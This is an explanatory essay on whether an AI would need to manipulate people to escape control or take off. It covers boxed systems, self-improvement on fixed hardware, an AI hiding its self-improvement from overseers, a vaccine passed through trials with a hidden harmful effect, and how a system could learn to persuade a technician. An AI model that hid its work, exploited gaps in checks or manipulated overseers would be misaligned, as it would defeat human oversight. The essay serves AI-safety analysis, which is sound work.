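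That figure deserves a lot of caution. Developers were hiring people and buying computers throughout the period it covers, so a system with a fixed stock of computers might start more slowly, or more quickly if AI researchers were much faster than human ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the measured progress may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms. This would matter a great deal for a boxed system, which can work on algorithms but can't collect new data from outside, and would have to make its own or ask for it.

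A more technical objection is that some improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In one of Davidson's examples, with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each input, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that invented the design and then bought far more computers would record the fourfold gain. A system that couldn't buy more computers might get only the 1.1-fold gain. Estimates of r made while companies were expanding would then be too high.

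Davidson accepts the objection but doubts that it changes much, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow enormously in that time. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model using the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

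The correction is modest, but it can change the conclusion. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, the correction depends on the logarithms of 3.3 and 2.5, and it lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, which still implies an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and progress would fizzle. Davidson says that measuring more often than once a year would shrink the correction, but even a small bias matters if the estimate of r is only slightly above 1. Davidson, who wrote a longer analysis of the question with Daniel Eth in 2025, wants companies to publish the data needed to determine how large the bias is.

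### The need for experiments

The more serious obstacle to improvement on fixed hardware is that AI research takes a lot of trial and error. Many ideas that ought to work don't, and researchers find this out by training models, which takes computing power. A system with a thousand good ideas but enough computing power to test only three isn't much better off than one with ten ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts "disagree wildly" about whether limits like this would stop the feedback loop.

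The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a simple model of the trade-off, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to analyse recent progress. The speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

Ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast with the same computers, and ten times as fast with ten times the computers. More hardware would therefore be very valuable to a self-improving system, but the system could still improve without it.

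A fixed supply of computers for experiments could still prevent a takeoff. In the doubling model, each doubling of efficiency doubled the research that AI workers could do in a month. If the supply of computers is fixed and matters as much as Greenblatt's model assumes, doubling the labour speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. With an r of 2, this raises q, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, from 0.71 to 0.97. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the total time for all the doublings rises from 41 months to about 29 years.

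But this is too pessimistic, because experiments also need less compute as software becomes more efficient. If each doubling halves the compute that every experiment needs, the same computers can run twice as many, and q goes back to 0.71. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and depends on what the system has to learn. A small model can stand in for a large one in some experiments, and those need less compute as software improves. Improvements that appear only at full scale still have to be tested at full scale. Much of the disagreement about fixed hardware is therefore about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

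"Fixed hardware" can also mean very different amounts of computing power. Davidson asks about a company with its existing data centres, whereas the alloy system might have a single server. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. A server that performed 3 × 10^15 operations a second would need about a century for even a tenth of that. The alloy system could modify its own code and adjust its existing network, but it couldn't train a successor from scratch in any useful time unless it first found enormous savings in computation, and it would have little capacity for the experiments needed to find them. The premise that a system needs more resources to keep improving is much more plausible for a machine confined to one server than for one with free use of a large company's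 data centres.

### AI's share of AI research so far

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort in the company's research organisation for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

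OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code for running models. Such gaps slow research as a whole, because people end up spending their time on the tasks agents do worst.

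These are measures of activity, and a company could run many more experiments without learning much more. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

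Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must get far more than twice as much work done to double the overall pace of progress. Capabilities grow through both better software and larger training runs, so software must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace by itself. If labour and experiments matter about equally, and computing for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelve times, though people are often poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

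Tadepalli disputes the step about computing for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more computers to test their ideas on. When Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, the same AI would have sped up progress much less without the new computers. The people who chose to buy those computers also knew they were paying for better AI, which counts against the premise that an AI would have to manipulate people into providing resources.

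Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which is what one would expect if a system could improve a great deal on fixed hardware. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because a company can keep its final training runs about the same size while running far more experiments to improve them. OpenAI's record is similar. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, scored about the same on a measure of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Almost all of the progress between them came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length, which also use computing power.

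None of this evidence measures what AI could do with a fixed stock of computers and no human help, because these companies had growing amounts of computing and people still directed the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI could design and develop its own successor "given enough compute", but that this hasn't happened yet. The evidence still makes it hard to insist that a takeoff must begin with manipulation, because AI systems are already speeding up their own development with resources that people gave them for that purpose.

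### What better software wouldn't provide

Suppose a boxed alloy system had enough computers to keep q at 0.7, and completed ten doublings in 39 months without asking for anything. Its overseers could still switch it off at any time. If they had asked it to improve itself, it could do so openly. If they had asked only for alloys, and would have stopped the project had they known it was improving itself, it would have to hide the self-improvement for more than three years. It might then have to deceive them to keep the resources it already had, even though it never needed more.

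At the end, its software would be about a thousand times as efficient, but the system would still be boxed and would need something more to act directly on the world. The late reading therefore still holds, provided that only people could give the system what it needed and that they would refuse if they understood. A system that already runs code on the internet or orders supplies for its developers starts with much of the access it would need, so it might need little more from people.

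## The argument that an isolated system without social understanding is limited

The other extreme is a boxed system with almost no understanding of people. It might excel at metallurgy but fail to recognize that the technician is tired or that the manager enjoys praise. Some people think building this kind of AI would keep people safe.

### Friedenbach's case

Friedenbach defended this view in 2015, in the discussion below *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a farewell to the rationality and AI risk forum LessWrong. He complained that its members reached firm conclusions about AI from thought experiments alone, such as that an AGI would outsmart people in every way as soon as someone switched it on. "By what mechanism?" he asked. He argued that an AI makes plans by running an algorithm on its data, and that if its developers gave it no social awareness, getting better at science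 wouldn't suddenly supply any. It could try to learn by experimenting on its overseers, but he expected them to notice.

He also denied that intelligence is a single scale. Human brains are highly specialised for social life, and he thought a machine would struggle to match their social ability. An AI could therefore speed up research in nanotechnology and medicine while being "utterly befuddled by social conventions". He advised leaving out any skill the job didn't require. A system that designs ways to build the first nanomachines needs to understand scientific papers, but not persuasive language, ethics or psychology. It also doesn't need a camera, and without one it couldn't see him going to unplug it.

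Another commenter, who agreed with much of this, argued that a system kept in a box would stay ignorant of people. To talk its way out, the commenter said, it would need to know a lot about human language, values and psychology, and no system could work this out from first principles. It could learn about people outside the box, but it couldn't get out without already having that knowledge. Someone else in the thread noted that recent advances in machine learning had all relied on very large datasets, and doubted that any system could infer the subtleties of human psychology from a few observations.

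Social knowledge is hardest to deduce from first principles when it concerns details. A good reasoner might deduce that whoever controls its power supply has goals and will respond to rewards, since almost any agent does. But it couldn't deduce that this particular technician is in debt, or that people tend to trust someone in a white coat, and a swindler relies on details like these. The argument leaves open whether a capable system could fill these gaps in some other way.

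The argument needs the box as well as the ignorance:

| | Knows little about people | Knows a lot about people |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed | Can offer only technical work | Could try to talk its overseers into giving it more |
| Connected | Could learn about people, or act without them | Could do all of these |

### Broad tasks and narrow ones

The commenter's main reservation was about the tasks people would give an AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, worried about a superintelligence told to make the world a better place. Such a system would have to know what people value, so its developers would give it much of the knowledge it needed to manipulate them. The worst outcome would then be only a small error away from the best one. The commenter thought developers could avoid the problem by building a less ambitious tool for a specific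 job.

Friedenbach and this commenter disagreed less than their exchange might suggest. The commenter accepted that a catastrophe followed from MIRI's assumptions, but thought those assumptions required a "perfect storm" of fast takeoff, overambition and poor oversight. Much of the dispute was therefore about which systems people would build.

A system with a narrow task, such as designing alloys, can seem harmless, so its developers may see little reason to isolate it properly. If they connect it to the internet, it can read more about human psychology than any person could. Another reply pointed out that companies already let software trade on markets and move robot arms because it is profitable, and that Friedenbach was taking for granted the caution that MIRI was trying to encourage. These replies suggest that boxed systems with no social knowledge might be rare, depending on whether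 developers still isolate their systems at all, but they don't show that such a system could get out.

Someone in the thread proposed an "aquarium", a sealed network with plenty of computing power and no outside connection, where researchers could watch an AI before deciding what to do next. Friedenbach said this was basically the kind of experiment he had in mind, and that experience with limited systems would show which safeguards larger ones needed. A hard takeoff would make learning this way difficult. Another reply noted that the period when a system is capable enough to teach researchers much but can still be contained might be short, and that researchers have only rough ways of measuring how capable it is.

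The thread also raised the case of a system that asks its overseers not to unplug it because it is about to find a cure for cancer. Friedenbach said that he would rush to the stop button and then eat his hat. The reply was that other people would revile him as the man who prevented a cure, and that he couldn't know the request was insincere. The system would need little eloquence, since its overseers would be reluctant to switch it off if it printed accurate results showing that its latest drug had shrunk nine tumours in ten. Good science can therefore keep a system running longer even if it has no grasp of people. The system would still be far from being let out, because overseers who want a cure have no obvious reason to connect it to anything.

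### The vaccine with a hidden effect

The commenter's last objection was that information alone can do harm. Suppose a boxed AI produces a formula for a cancer vaccine that also makes everyone who takes it infertile. The AI would need no machinery or network, because people would make and administer the vaccine themselves.

Friedenbach agreed that this could happen by accident, because any change to the human body has side effects. He said he would gladly have such a vaccine, provided doctors gave it to people over 45 or froze patients' eggs first. But he thought it was "crazy" to think a machine with no knowledge of people could plan the deception while its programmers were searching its goals for signs of deceit. The commenter replied that a superintelligence could deceive the programmers too, and that even simple AI systems can baffle people who inspect their code.

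A system that planned this deception would need to know four things, or at least act as if it knew them: that the vaccine causes infertility, that its overseers would reject it for that reason, which tests they would run, and why releasing it would be worthwhile anyway. A good vaccine designer might well know the effect on fertility from biology. Knowing that the overseers would object, and why release would still be worthwhile, seems to require an understanding of people. Predicting the tests requires less of it, because medical papers describe how long trials last and what they measure. A system that had read them could treat a trial as a set of checks with known gaps, much as a chess engine treats its opponent as a set of legal moves. It could then mislead its overseers without knowing what they were thinking.

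The system would still need a motive to cause infertility deliberately. If it scores a point for every vaccine that passes a trial, it has a reason to get vaccines through, but no reason to make anyone infertile. Infertility could still result without being either planned or a matter of chance, since the system might leave the side effect in place only because removing it takes effort and the trial doesn't check for it.

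Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 possible vaccines work against the cancer, 50 of them cause infertility, and the trial catches 40 of the harmful ones. Ten of the 960 vaccines that pass are then harmful, so a system that picks one at random will pick a harmful one about 1% of the time. If whatever makes a vaccine harmful also tends to make it unusually effective, five of the 20 most effective vaccines that pass might be harmful, and a system that picks at random among those 20 would pick a harmful one 25% of the time. A system that aimed to cause infertility and understood the trial would always pick one of the ten harmful vaccines that pass. Friedenbach is right that a socially ignorant system is unlikely to choose that way, but its risk of picking a harmful vaccine could still be much higher than the 1% from random selection.

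The vaccine is dangerous because the overseers don't know everything about it, but technical work can also be dangerous when everyone understands it perfectly. In *Information hazards*, Bostrom defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will do harm or help someone else do it. An AI that accurately described how to make a new poison would create such a hazard, even if it deceived no one and aimed only to answer the question. Whoever used the poison would supply the bad intentions and any social skill that the crime required.

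### Designs that keep people out

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant developed the idea of leaving out social knowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" to mean an AI's models of what people want or approve of, or of how people think. They asked researchers to put more effort into safe AGI designs that work without such models, alongside designs that use them.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and its overseers first try it on data from imaginary cities. If the resulting plans look good, they probably are good if the AGI knows nothing about what its overseers like, but they may merely look good if it has learned what the overseers approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which raises the student's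 mark but makes it a worse guide to what the student knows.

An AGI that learns its overseers' tastes can make their approval a much weaker sign that a plan is good. Suppose half of its plans are good, and the overseers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AGI doesn't model the overseers, they also approve 20% of the bad ones, so the chance that an approved plan is good is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If it has learned their tastes and they approve 80% of the bad ones, the chance falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, which is barely above the 50% chance before they reviewed the plan.

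Leaving out human models doesn't completely solve this problem. If the overseers keep rejecting plans and adjusting the AGI until they like the result, they also select for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this selection because it is weaker than the selection inside a system that constantly works out what people will approve.

They also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is close to a system that manipulates them, so a programming mistake might turn the first into the second. Accidentally reversing the sign of the objective would also make a system built to satisfy people try to frustrate them, while one built to solve abstract puzzles would only fail to solve them. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might even be able to suffer.

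A system that doesn't model humans is hard to use. Most people want AI to do things for people, and it is difficult to describe a good transit system, for example, without mentioning passengers. Developers would have to restate each job as a technical problem that doesn't refer to human wishes, and they might leave out something important. Kumar and Garrabrant also ask what people would do with an AI that could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, since having such an AI wouldn't by itself produce a good future.

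It may also be difficult to keep a system ignorant of people. Even puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. The scientific papers that Friedenbach wanted his system to read contain much more, including what researchers care about, which tests they trust and what mistakes they tend to make. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human writing and video, but such an AI would still need some source from which to learn chemistry.

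*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a design of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers would train a system in a sandbox to be very good at science, technology, engineering and mathematics while learning little about people. The hope is that it would be very unlikely to deceive anyone, and probably unable to. Hubinger, then at MIRI, judged all 11 proposals by four standards: whether the training objective is good (outer alignment), whether the system really adopts it (inner alignment), whether the system is practical to train compared with its rivals, and whether it performs as well as they do.

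STEM AI is weakest on performance, because much useful work involves people. Hubinger wanted safe designs to reduce the risk from other AI systems too, for instance by helping with alignment research or by giving their developers a decisive strategic advantage. A system that knew only science could help with the mathematics of alignment, but not with working out what people want from AI. It might invent something that gave its developers that advantage, but everyone else's safety would then depend on how the developers used it.

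Human oversight also tends to teach an isolated system about people. If developers reward the system whenever inspectors approve of its reasoning, it learns what inspectors approve of. Developers can inspect its reasoning without using the results in training, but then they lose one way of correcting it.

### Keeping the knowledge and removing the agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which may know a great deal about people but doesn't try to achieve anything. It would lack agency, which the paper defines as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. One part of it would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Someone might ask whether an alloy will crack at 900 degrees and get an answer of 4%, then ask whether a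 technician will open a suspicious email and get an answer of 30%. The system would estimate both in the same way and would have no goal that either outcome could help or hinder.

The proposal resembles Hawkins's picture of intelligence as a map without goals, but Bengio and colleagues don't expect a system to remain free of goals by default. They want to train the system to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, since a system that imitates people may learn to lie as they do. They would also keep its training objective independent of its effects on the world. Even an honest forecast can change events, as when a prediction about an election influences voters, so they would ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, which would bring it closer to the single best solution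 to its training objective.

Bengio and colleagues propose three main uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists with their research, helping to develop superintelligent AI more safely, and checking AI agents' actions before they happen. They include the last use because they expect that companies may build agents anyway, and it requires knowledge of people. Suppose an agent is about to send an email, the operator allows at most a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and Scientist AI estimates the chance at 2%. Scientist AI would then block the email. A system that knew nothing about people couldn't make that estimate, because it couldn't judge whether the email was likely to deceive its reader.

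Scientist AI would not be able to carry out tasks itself. It could design an experiment, but a person or another system would have to run it, and a company that wanted an AI to manage its orders would still need an agent. Someone could also misuse it by asking which argument would most easily mislead a safety committee and then using the answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest a second copy of the system that would withhold answers likely to influence the world in unethical ways, but this would help only if the person asking couldn't remove the second copy.

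The proposal is a research plan, and it is not yet known whether its methods would keep agency out of a superhuman system. If they did, the system could model people very well without ever manipulating anyone on its own initiative. If they failed, its overseers would face an agent that already understood them, which might not be the case if STEM AI failed.

### A boxed system asked for a new alloy

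Suppose the overseers of the boxed alloy system ask it for a metal that will let turbine blades run hotter. It has plenty of data on metals but no social modelling. It can print recipes, predictions and requests for more measurements, and people do everything else.

| Stage | What the system supplies | What people must do | Harm that could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | Describe the job and provide data | The system solves the wrong problem, because the request left something out |
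| Testing | A recipe and its predicted properties | Buy the metals, melt them and test the result | Poisonous dust or a fire in the laboratory |
| Production | A cheaper manufacturing method | Approve it and build the plant | Pollution that nobody thought to measure |
| Use | Nothing further | Fit the blades and inspect them | Cracks that appear after several years |
| Publication | The same recipe | Decide who may see it | Someone uses the alloy in a weapon |

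The system couldn't flatter the manager or invent a story to suit the technician's worries. It could still truthfully ask for a bigger computer to run a more accurate simulation. That takes no social skill, and overseers who want the alloy may well agree. They have less reason to agree to a network connection, which an alloy doesn't obviously require, and the system wouldn't know how to win them over.

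The overseers can limit most of these harms without knowing anything about the system's goals. Suppose the blades crack after six years. If a manufacturer fits them to 300 turbines a year, 1,800 turbines will have bad blades before anyone finds out. If it fits them to only ten a year until the first set has lasted six years, only 60 will. This kind of caution causes long delays if the system works very fast. A laboratory that can test four alloys a month would need more than four years to test 200 recipes, and a system in the middle of a hard takeoff might produce that many in a morning. The overseers would be tempted to skip some tests, particularly if a rival company was already doing so.

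Even 1,800 failing turbines wouldn't amount to a takeover, because the system doesn't control the blades and people can stop making them. The two fields that Friedenbach chose, nanotechnology and medicine, are less reassuring. A vaccine might reach billions of people before a slow side effect appeared. Some nanomachines might be able to copy themselves, and then people would no longer control how many there were. One gram of machines that doubled every day would weigh more than a tonne after 20 days.

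A mistake in a design like that could cause a catastrophe even if the system had deceived nobody and had no plans for people. The necessity claim, taken literally, would then be false. This could happen only if the overseers released the machines without enough testing, so the system's social ignorance would protect the overseers only if they also restricted what they let it design.

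## Whether social skill would come with general intelligence

Friedenbach expected a system built without social awareness to continue to lack it, however good the system became at science. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) that social skill is a cognitive ability like any other, and that people who picture a superintelligent machine as bookish underestimate it.

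Yudkowsky regards enthusiasm and social skill as cognitive, writing that "social skills reside in the brain, not the liver." He thinks people miss this because the word "intelligence" reminds them of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, so they conclude that success depends on something else. IQ tests measure fairly small differences among people, whereas Yudkowsky means the general intelligence that all people share and mice lack. Chimpanzees don't have enough of it to run a company or teach physics. An AI with far more of it than people have should therefore outdo them at predicting and manipulating others, as well as at chess.

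*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument. It defines artificial intelligence as everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including whatever lets an orator move a crowd to tears.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine can't be charming, but it doesn't show that machines will develop charm and scientific ability together. Brains also control breathing, and nobody expects a theorem-proving program to do that. The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar gap, because chimpanzees lack language, schooling and much else. Their inability to run companies or do physics therefore doesn't show that one ability underlies both.

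### One ability or many

Some evidence suggests that people have specialised social abilities. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and tools, but much better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. If the children's advantage came only from greater general intelligence, they should have done better on both kinds of problem. But the testers were human, which may have helped the children on the social problems.

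Yudkowsky's own chapter gives a reason to think machines might find people hard to understand. People can put themselves in one another's place because human minds are alike, but he writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. A machine that different from us would have to learn about embarrassment by observing people rather than from its own experience.

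*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" in different senses. Sometimes the word covers nearly all the mental work people do, sometimes it means a single quantity that can go up or down, and sometimes it means just skill at forecasting and planning. A system that can do nearly all human mental work has social skill by definition, but its abilities may not form a single quantity that could increase in a runaway process. A system that is superb at planning might never learn to deal with people.

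A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for most human reasoning. The reader cited the author Tim Ferriss, who applied the same learning methods to languages, investing and writing. Another reader suspected that successful people invent explanations for their success afterwards, and that we never hear from those who used the same methods and failed. The first reader thought both accounts were partly true.

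The critique is right that the ability to plan doesn't come with facts about people. But a perfect planner might still be able to learn those facts, so much of the dispute is about what it would need to learn them from.

### Building one skill with another

Bostrom accepts that AI systems might have very different strengths, but argues that a system able to improve its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach". If it were good enough at AI research, it could build itself the social skill it lacked, much as engineers build other software.

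People have built programs with skills they lacked themselves. The engineers who made the Go program AlphaGo couldn't have beaten the champion Lee Sedol, but their program did in 2016, after learning from games between people and then from games against itself.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) explains why social skill is harder than Go to learn through simulation. Go has exact rules, so a program can simulate the game perfectly and always knows who won. It can simulate people only as well as it already understands them, and it needs outside data to find out where it is wrong.

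Suppose the alloy system builds a simulated technician who responds well to flattery, then practises on the simulation for a million conversations. If flattery makes the real technician suspicious, the practice has made the system worse at persuading him. Skill at AI research can supply a good training method, but not the facts about the technician that the system lacks. Bostrom's claim is therefore much more convincing for a system that has plenty of data about people, or can get it.

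### How much a system could infer from very little

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need surprisingly little data. In his May 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and receives a message through stars that brighten and dim. The message arrives at one bit per second, and its first part, about four million bits, takes a month and a half. Over the following decades, scientists work out that the message is a series of pictures from another universe and infer much of that universe's physics.

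Much later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word for "rock". Psychologists guess how such creatures might have evolved and how they think, and plan how to talk them into letting humanity out of its simulated universe. The creatures think far more slowly than humans, so humanity needs the equivalent of only about half an hour of their time to learn their psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. In this story, humanity represents the AI and the creatures represent its overseers.

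Yudkowsky argues that people mistake how much humans learn from data for the most that anyone could learn from it, which is much more. In theory, one bit can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Thirty-three well-chosen bits could therefore identify any one of eight billion people, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion.

But Yudkowsky also notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A terabyte of alloy measurements might therefore reveal almost nothing about the technician. The people in the story had much better evidence, because they could see the creatures and watch them try to communicate, and they already had a science of psychology from studying themselves. They also had millennia to think. A fast boxed system might have the equivalent of that time, but if its developers gave it only data on metals, it would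 have little information about people to reason from.

The story's best-known claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. In a discussion at Understanding AI, one reader objected that three frames of passive observation aren't enough to conclude much of anything. But Yudkowsky claims only that the system would be considering the theory, perhaps ranked below Newton's. Considering a theory is much easier than having good reason to believe it. A system could likewise list "flattery works on him" and "flattery annoys him" as hypotheses without knowing what to say to the technician.

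### Why feedback matters

Sotala's review of research on human experts suggests that intelligence and long experience aren't enough to make someone good at judging people. It includes the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Those who perform well include weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters. Those who perform badly include clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, people who select staff and people who interpret lie-detector tests.

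Most of the bad performers judge people, unlike most of the good ones. The difference in performance is probably due to feedback. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right. A parole officer may wait years to find out about one prisoner, and never learns how someone who stayed in prison would have behaved outside. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that intuition becomes trustworthy only when there are stable patterns to learn and people get quick, clear feedback while learning them.

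Sotala concludes that an AI wouldn't necessarily need much interaction of its own, so the point above may support Friedenbach less than it seems to. Chess players learn a great deal by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. An AI could do the same with forums, emails and videos, by predicting how someone will respond and then checking. Sotala also cites research in which software used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. A subject that human experts can't master may therefore be easier for a machine that can find weaker patterns in more data.

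Recordings show how people responded to what someone said, but not how they would have responded to something else. This limitation is easy to miss in Sotala's comparison with chess. If confident speakers won more arguments in old forum threads, it may be because they sounded confident or because they were confident only when they were right. The direct way to find out is to try different messages on comparable people.

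Suppose a system wants to know which of two messages makes people more favourable to a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. One message is really 4 points better on average. People's answers vary a lot for other reasons, and we can assume a standard deviation of 25 points. The usual standards for such a trial are 5% significance, meaning that it would wrongly find a difference between equally good messages only 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real 4-point difference 80% of the time. The number of people needed for each message is

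n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 4² ≈ 613.

The trial therefore needs about 1,226 people in total. The number depends on the square of the difference, so detecting a small difference takes many more people.

| Real difference between messages | People needed per message |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 25 |
| 10 points | 98 |
| 4 points | 613 |
| 2 points | 2,453 |

A boxed system with five overseers can't run any of these trials. If it tried one message on three overseers and another on two, the message that was really 4 points better would come out ahead only about 57% of the time. A system that talked to a million people a day could run about 800 daily trials of 1,226 people each.

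The widely used system would still need some way to measure the results and combine them across conversations. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh can't learn which of two messages its last thousand users preferred, but its developers can find out and may train the next version on what they learn.

The boxed system has one advantage in that it only needs to learn what works on a single technician, whom it can study for years. Suppose his answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of only 10 points. The same formula then gives 98 conversations per message, or 196 in all, which would take most of a year at one per working day. This is still optimistic, because it assumes that he forgets each conversation before the next and never notices the experiment. A manipulator doesn't need 80% power, and might act on a hunch if failure had minor consequences. But one suspicious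 remark might make the technician switch the boxed system off.

### What training on human writing supplies

Much of this debate assumed that an AI would begin with science or programming and learn about people later, if at all. Language models reversed this order, because they first learn to predict human writing, including arguments, novels, apologies and sales manuals. Predicting what a character will say after discovering that a letter is forged requires some grasp of what the character believed before. The recordings that Sotala thought an AI might download became the main training material.

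Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, which gives it direct feedback on what people like. A boxed system made this way would know a great deal about human weaknesses before it started designing alloys. It wouldn't know this particular technician, but it would start with much better guesses about them than a system trained only on data about metals.

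Theory-of-mind tests show how uneven this knowledge can be. In the classic test, a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The test-taker has to separate her belief from the facts to answer correctly that she will look in the basket. Models' training data includes many versions of this story, so researchers write new ones.

*SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) tested models on short stories, such as one in which a woman takes a sealed can of mouldy crisps to a supermarket till. Models usually recognised what the character didn't know, in this case that the crisps were mouldy. But GPT-4o was right only 49.5% of the time about what the character would do next, and only 15.3% of the time about whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. With reminders and step-by-step guidance, its scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%. It seems to have had most of the necessary knowledge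 but often failed to use it.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues made the stories harder in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2025) by using a program to search for plots that models handled badly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's as low as 0%. These figures describe the worst cases the program found, and the models did badly partly because they failed to track where people and objects were. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better.

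In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues tested whether models could use what they knew about a listener. Each persuader chose which facts to reveal to get a target to pick a particular one of three policy proposals. When the target was a strictly rational program, the models did very well if the researchers told them what the target knew and wanted. If they had to find this out by asking, they did worse than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well either way. The models nevertheless beat human persuaders when the targets were people.

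The last result matters for the necessity claim because the models persuaded people without doing well at the social modelling that persuasion seemed to require. They may have relied on fluent general arguments that work on many listeners. A failed theory-of-mind test is therefore poor evidence that a system is harmless. A boxed system might still struggle if its overseers, like the rational program, responded only to facts that bore on their own concerns.

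### Which skills would appear first

The views about intelligence predict different things about the order in which an AI would acquire its skills.

| View | Expected order | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Scientific and social skill rise together | A system far better than people at science that stays poor at handling people |
| Many separate abilities | The order depends on developers' aims and data | Training in one field regularly improves unrelated skills |
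| AI research builds the rest | AI research comes first, then whatever the system chooses to build | A superhuman AI researcher tries to build social skill and can't |

Older AI systems fit the second view. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that programs mastered chess without "understanding" and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that narrow programs like these rank below people on a single scale of intelligence, even when they beat people at one task, because they can do little else. A single scale therefore hides which abilities a system has. A system brilliant at metallurgy and hopeless with people might get the same overall score as one with the opposite strengths, but the two would pose very different risks in a locked room.

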